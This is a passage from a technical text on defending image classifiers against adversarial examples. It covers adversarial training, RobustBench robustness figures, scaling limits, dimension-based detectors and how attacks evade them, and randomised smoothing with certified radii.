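In the earlier example of a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, the image is 0.5 away from the boundary and the attacker may use any perturbation up to a length of 1.74. Suppose a defender finds one adversarial example, adds it to the training set with the right label, and so corrects every point within 0.5 of it. The part of the boundary within the attacker's reach is a flat disc with a radius of 1.67. Covering that disc would take more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ such corrections, which would protect only one image. Many scattered pockets would be no easier to remove this way, since correcting one would not correct the others.

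Training can, however, correct many points at once. A linear classifier can only shift or tilt its whole boundary, so correcting one point changes its answer for a vast number of others. A deep network can make a general correction like this or change its boundary only around the single point. If a region is broad because the network relies on a faint pattern, giving that pattern less weight moves the boundary away from the image in every direction at once. In this sense, broad regions with a common cause are easier to defend against than unrelated pockets, provided that the training examples push the network towards the general correction.

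### Why random noise in training does little

Random noise produces such examples with the least computation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one maxout network on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by 0.25, and another on digits with each pixel changed by a random amount between −0.25 and 0.25. Single-step attacks of the same size still caused errors on 86.2% and 90.4% of test digits, respectively, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. Both networks' average confidence in their wrong answers was more than 97%.

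Training on noisy images fails as a defence because random noise is almost perpendicular to the direction that increases the loss most, and half of the time it lowers the loss. The network therefore almost never trains on a hard example. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel and a flat boundary lies 1.0 from the image. The network then misclassifies only about 0.003% of the noisy copies, although an attack of the same overall size as the noise could move the image seven times the distance to the boundary.

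### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training replaces the random perturbation with the most harmful one the defender can find. It looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where L is the loss, f_θ is the network and y is the true label of image x. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. Since the weights change all the time, the attack has to start afresh for every batch of images.

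For a linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the inner problem has an exact solution. The classifier is right when y(w·x + b) is positive, and the worst perturbation within an L-infinity budget of ε reduces this quantity to

y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Training now takes into account how much each weight helps the attacker. In the earlier example of cats and trucks, the faint pattern shifts each pixel value by 0.01, while the attacker can shift it by 0.031. A unit of weight on the pattern therefore moves the score 0.01 towards the correct class but lets the attacker move it 0.031 the other way, so training removes that weight. A unit of weight on the bright or dark patch moves the score 0.3 towards the correct class and still lets the attacker move it back by only 0.031, so training keeps it.

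Adversarial training resembles a standard penalty on the size of the weights, except that its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough to classify the attacked images correctly, while the effect of a standard penalty does not fade. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, but a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left a maxout network with errors on more than 5% of its training data.

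They used the fast gradient sign method for the inner problem, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network needed 1,600 units per layer instead of 240 to learn the harder task. Adversarial training also lowered this larger network's error rate on ordinary digits, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

They found that attacks made for the original network fooled the new one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than attacks made for the new network itself. In hindsight this looks suspicious, because an attacker who knows a network's gradients should do better than one who doesn't. The new network's gradients may have become a poor guide to its errors. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on single-step attacks still fail against attacks with many steps.

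*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives recent figures for this failure on CIFAR-10. Training with the fast gradient sign method worked fairly well at small budgets, with 61.58% robust accuracy at 4/255. At 16/255, the network classified 74.61% of ordinary images correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Two modified single-step methods avoided the collapse, with robust accuracy of 22.50% and 25.89%. Such a collapse is possible because a network can lower the loss after a single step either by moving its boundary away from the image or by bending its loss so that the gradient no longer leads to the boundary.

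Mądry and colleagues therefore used projected gradient descent for the inner problem. With a ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation, but the resulting robustness has held up against years of stronger attacks.

### How robust the best networks are

The table follows the best-known results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All but the last come from RobustBench.

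| Year | Main ingredients | Accuracy, no attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training with many steps | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
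| 2025 | Vision transformer, 50 million generated images | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 2024 result was still the highest on RobustBench in April 2026. The network in the last row, which was not in that ranking, comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. They also trained a smaller transformer with and without generated images. Trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images, it withstood a 40-step attack on 56.85% of test images. With nine generated images for every real one, that rose to 73.77%. A network evidently needs far more examples to learn to classify correctly everywhere within the budget than to classify just the original photographs correctly.

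In May 2026, the best downloadable ImageNet network listed in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 59.68% at the smaller budget of 4/255. Two years earlier, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reported 71.0% for a network with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion pictures. To reduce the computation, they trained first on small pictures with single-step attacks, then briefly on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. Although they trained only against L-infinity attacks, the network was also more robust to other kinds, beating earlier networks trained against L-infinity attacks by about 14 percentage points on L2 attacks and 13 on L1 attacks.

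All these figures are upper bounds, and different attacks have lowered some of them. One method adds to a finished network an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the new operation lowered the figure to 73.10%. Another defence on the list dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators tried perturbations made for the network it was based on.

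Measuring the geometry along an attack's path can't replace running the attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of projected gradient descent against small networks trained on pictures of clothes. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients turned by similar amounts from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks much better, but that number is itself a measure of how well they withstand the attack.

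### A possible ceiling, and images that mislead people

The network that reached 73.71% came out of a study of how far more computing power could take adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks on 233 combinations of size and training set, then fitted the loss with

A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

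where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E stays. They also modelled how the constants depend on the quality of the generated images. Even with perfect images and unlimited computing power, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting that far would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

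To find out why the curve might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three people and GPT-4 classified the attacked images, and the people then classified the originals. The people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

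In 727 of the attacked images, too few of the four people could still recognise the original class, so these images were judged invalid. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like an object of another class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

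This finding undermines a basic assumption of the field, that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter an image's true class. The assumption seems safe for attacks on standard networks, whose perturbations look like static. But attacks on a very robust network have to change what people see, and 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that in a 32 × 32 image. The 727 images therefore aren't adversarial examples by the definition used from the start.

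The figure is rough, because all three people were members of the research team and pictures this small are sometimes hard to recognise even unaltered. The two estimates of 90% may also match so closely partly by luck, because one extrapolates from training runs of around 10²¹ operations to runs a billion times larger.

Invalid images also don't strictly limit a network's score. A classifier that kept the original label for every point within the budget would get a perfect score, even if a picture of a horse now looked like a deer to everyone. Such a classifier can exist as long as no two test images with different labels are within 16/255 of each other. But it would disagree with people about what the altered pictures show, so nobody would want to train for that. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark and designing attacks that respect the true class.

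Wu and colleagues later reached 74.97%, only 1.3 percentage points higher, which fits the prediction of slow progress. However, they used a different architecture, and the scaling laws cover only one family of convolutional networks.

### Detecting adversarial examples by local dimension

A defender who can't move the boundary far enough might still recognise adversarial inputs and refuse to classify them. Ma and colleagues proposed detecting these inputs by estimating the dimension of the data around each one. They assumed that an ordinary image lies on a data manifold with few dimensions, while an attack can change every pixel value and so moves the image into a region with many more.

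The estimate relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points spread evenly over a surface, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours, and in a solid it takes in eight times as many. In m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ. For an input whose k nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ to r_k, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is

−1 / [the average of ln(rᵢ/r_k) over the k neighbours].

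The estimate is high when most of the neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, an adversarial point and a normal one have equally many neighbours at the same average distance, so density measures don't distinguish them, but the estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. Their detector computes the estimate in every layer of the network, typically from the 20 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 ordinary images. A simple classifier then learns to separate adversarial inputs from normal and noisy ones. The detector generally did better than earlier ones against five kinds of attack.

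The detector's neighbours are all ordinary images, so its dimension estimate describes how those images lie around the input, not how far an attacker can move within the adversarial region. If the ordinary images were spread evenly over a flat sheet, the estimate for a point on the sheet, using all the images within a distance of 1, would be 2. Moving the point straight up off the sheet by a distance of 1 would put the same neighbours between 1 and 1.41 away and raise the estimate to 6.5, even though neither the sheet nor any decision region had changed.

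A high value may therefore mean only that the input is some distance from ordinary images. In pixel space, an adversarial perturbation is tiny compared with the distance between photographs, so it hardly affects the estimate. A network's layers amplify the perturbation, which fits Ma and colleagues' observation that the difference is most pronounced in the deeper layers.

If the detector responds to this, an attacker can escape it by changing the image further, until it lies among real members of the wrong class. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested this with two attacks that have a confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong class's score must exceed the others. The C&W attack looks for a change with a small L2 norm, and the elastic-net attack also favours a small L1 norm. The table shows the share of altered CIFAR-10 images that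 the detector caught.

| Attack | Images used to train the detector | Confidence 0 | Confidence 20 | Confidence 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | Same attack, same confidence | 89.2% | 43.2% | 40.4% |
| C&W | Same attack, five confidence settings | 44.6% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| Elastic-net | Same attack, same confidence | 42.9% | 46.9% | 41.3% |
| Elastic-net | Same attack, five confidence settings | 42.9% | 43.3% | 43.1% |

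The detector worked well only against the mildest version of the C&W attack, and not even then when it was shown a mixture of confidence settings. Attacks made for a different network also got past it. On handwritten digits, the strongest elastic-net attack reduced the target network's accuracy to 1.8%, and the detector caught about 31% of the altered digits. None of these attacks took the detector into account, so an attack designed to evade it would presumably do better.

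Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial images lie in the same connected region as real images of the class the network mistakes them for, which helps to explain the result. There may be no natural gap between the two for a detector to find, so the detector has to draw its own boundary, and an attacker can cross that as well as the classifier's.

Newer detectors probably share this weakness. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a dark square across the picture and average the uncertainty of the network's answers. The answers are less stable for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, as one would expect if most attacks stop soon after crossing the boundary. A high-confidence attack would therefore be a harder test. The method was right in more than 62% of cases for most combinations of network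 and attack, and in 96.5% for the best.

*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) describes a more promising defence, based on statistical differences between natural and adversarial images. It correctly classified 94.16% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 67.53% under attacks adapted to it, close to the best adversarially trained networks of the same size. Defences often look best in their designers' own tests, so confirming the 67.53% figure would take sustained attempts by others to break the defence.

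### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing has the network classify many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. It does not try to repair the network's own decision boundary. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised defences from RobustBench because these often only make attacks harder to compute. They make an exception for defences with provable guarantees, and cite the 2019 work on smoothing by Cohen and colleagues as an example.

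The guarantee converts a share of volume into a distance. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ in each pixel value, and the network gives a share p of the noisy copies the winning label, with p above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations, that has a share p below it.

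The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud by r. If a region contains a share p of the cloud before the move, that share falls most when the region is a half-space and the cloud moves straight towards its boundary. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. This is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network, however irregular its regions are.

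With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. At p = 90% it is 0.32. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.95. More noise would extend the radius at a given p, but it also hides more of the picture, which lowers p.

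The radius is the distance that Ford and colleagues calculated from error rates in noise. For an ordinary network this distance was only a prediction, but taking a vote over noisy copies of the image makes it a guarantee, because a thin region of errors next to the image contains too few of the copies to change the result.

If the network's boundary is flat, more than half of the noisy copies lie on the same side as the image, so the vote agrees with the network's original answer and the boundary does not move. Smoothing therefore removes adversarial regions that are narrow compared with the noise, but broad ones remain unless training has pushed them back. Training on noisy images is still useful, because the network has to classify them well for the vote to certify anything, and doing so keeps broad error regions a few σ away from the image.

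The certified distance is small against an attacker with an L-infinity budget. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 2.7 of the 256 levels is enough to reach the certified distance of 0.58, and the usual budget is 8 levels. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, changing each value by less than half a level is enough.

Other methods prove robustness in the L-infinity norm directly, by calculating how far a perturbation could move each unit in the network. RobustBench lists one such CIFAR-10 network from 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% for perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under the strongest attacks was 32.64%, so almost all the images that withstood the attacks were provably robust. However, the network classified only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

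### What each explanation recommends

If near-linearity makes networks fragile, the remedy is a more strongly non-linear network, which Goodfellow and colleagues hoped better training methods would make possible. If the cause is unconstrained directions, the remedy is to control how the output varies around the data manifold. If features interfere with one another, it should help to spread them out or to separate the classes more clearly in the hidden layers. If networks rely on fragile patterns, it should help to train them on data, or against attacks, that make those patterns useless.

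RobustBench includes defences from 2019 and 2020 that resemble several of these ideas. Their scores on CIFAR-10, at perturbation budgets of about 8/255, vary widely.

| Approach | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Non-linear units that keep only the strongest signals in each layer | 7.40% |
| Manifold regularisation | 1.35% |
| Separating the classes in the hidden layers | 0.28% |
| Making the network's gradients look like natural images | 0.26% |
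| Penalising the curvature of the loss | 38.50% |
| Keeping the loss close to linear around each image | 52.84% |

The defences in the last two rows make the loss straighter and gain robustness, while the most non-linear defence in the table has very little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that linearity makes networks vulnerable, but the linear argument can accommodate it. An attack depends on how much the loss can rise within the budget, so a loss that is straight but nearly level is safe. A straight loss also makes the gradient an accurate guide to how the loss changes within the budget, so training against attacks of a few steps protects against attacks of many. Non-linearity by itself often only makes the errors harder for gradient attacks to find.

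The low scores in the other rows don't refute the explanations behind them, because each score measures only one way of applying an explanation. The row on gradients does suggest that robust networks have recognisable gradients because they are robust, and that giving a network such gradients doesn't make it robust, at least in the form tried there.

Some recommendations have barely been tested. Nobody has trained networks directly to have lower-dimensional class regions, although robust networks tend to have them, and the evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition is mixed. According to the inevitability theorems, every defence would fail beyond some distance, but for natural images the known limits are too weak to explain current robustness scores. Concentration of measure also suggests that lowering the error rate would help, but lowering it on ordinary images alone isn't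 enough, because the standard network in RobustBench makes few errors on them and has no robustness.

Adversarial training, in contrast, underlies all ten of the best CIFAR-10 entries, but this success does not favour any one explanation. The training penalises large gradients, discards fragile features, and constrains the network's behaviour off the data manifold, so it should help under every explanation except the strictest inevitability claim.

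A more specific prediction follows from the features argument, that robust networks will be less accurate because they have to give up patterns that really do predict the class. Mądry and colleagues' network was more than seven percentage points less accurate than one with standard training. However, Wu and colleagues' transformer is slightly more accurate on ordinary images than the standard network, at 95.76% against 94.78%. It had millions of extra images and a different architecture, so a standard network with the same advantages might still be more accurate, but most of the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 has turned out to be avoidable.

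Adversarial training may make networks less accurate on pictures altered in some other ways. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption. Fog, however, lowers the contrast over large areas of a picture, and a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns probably has little left to use when the strong ones fade.
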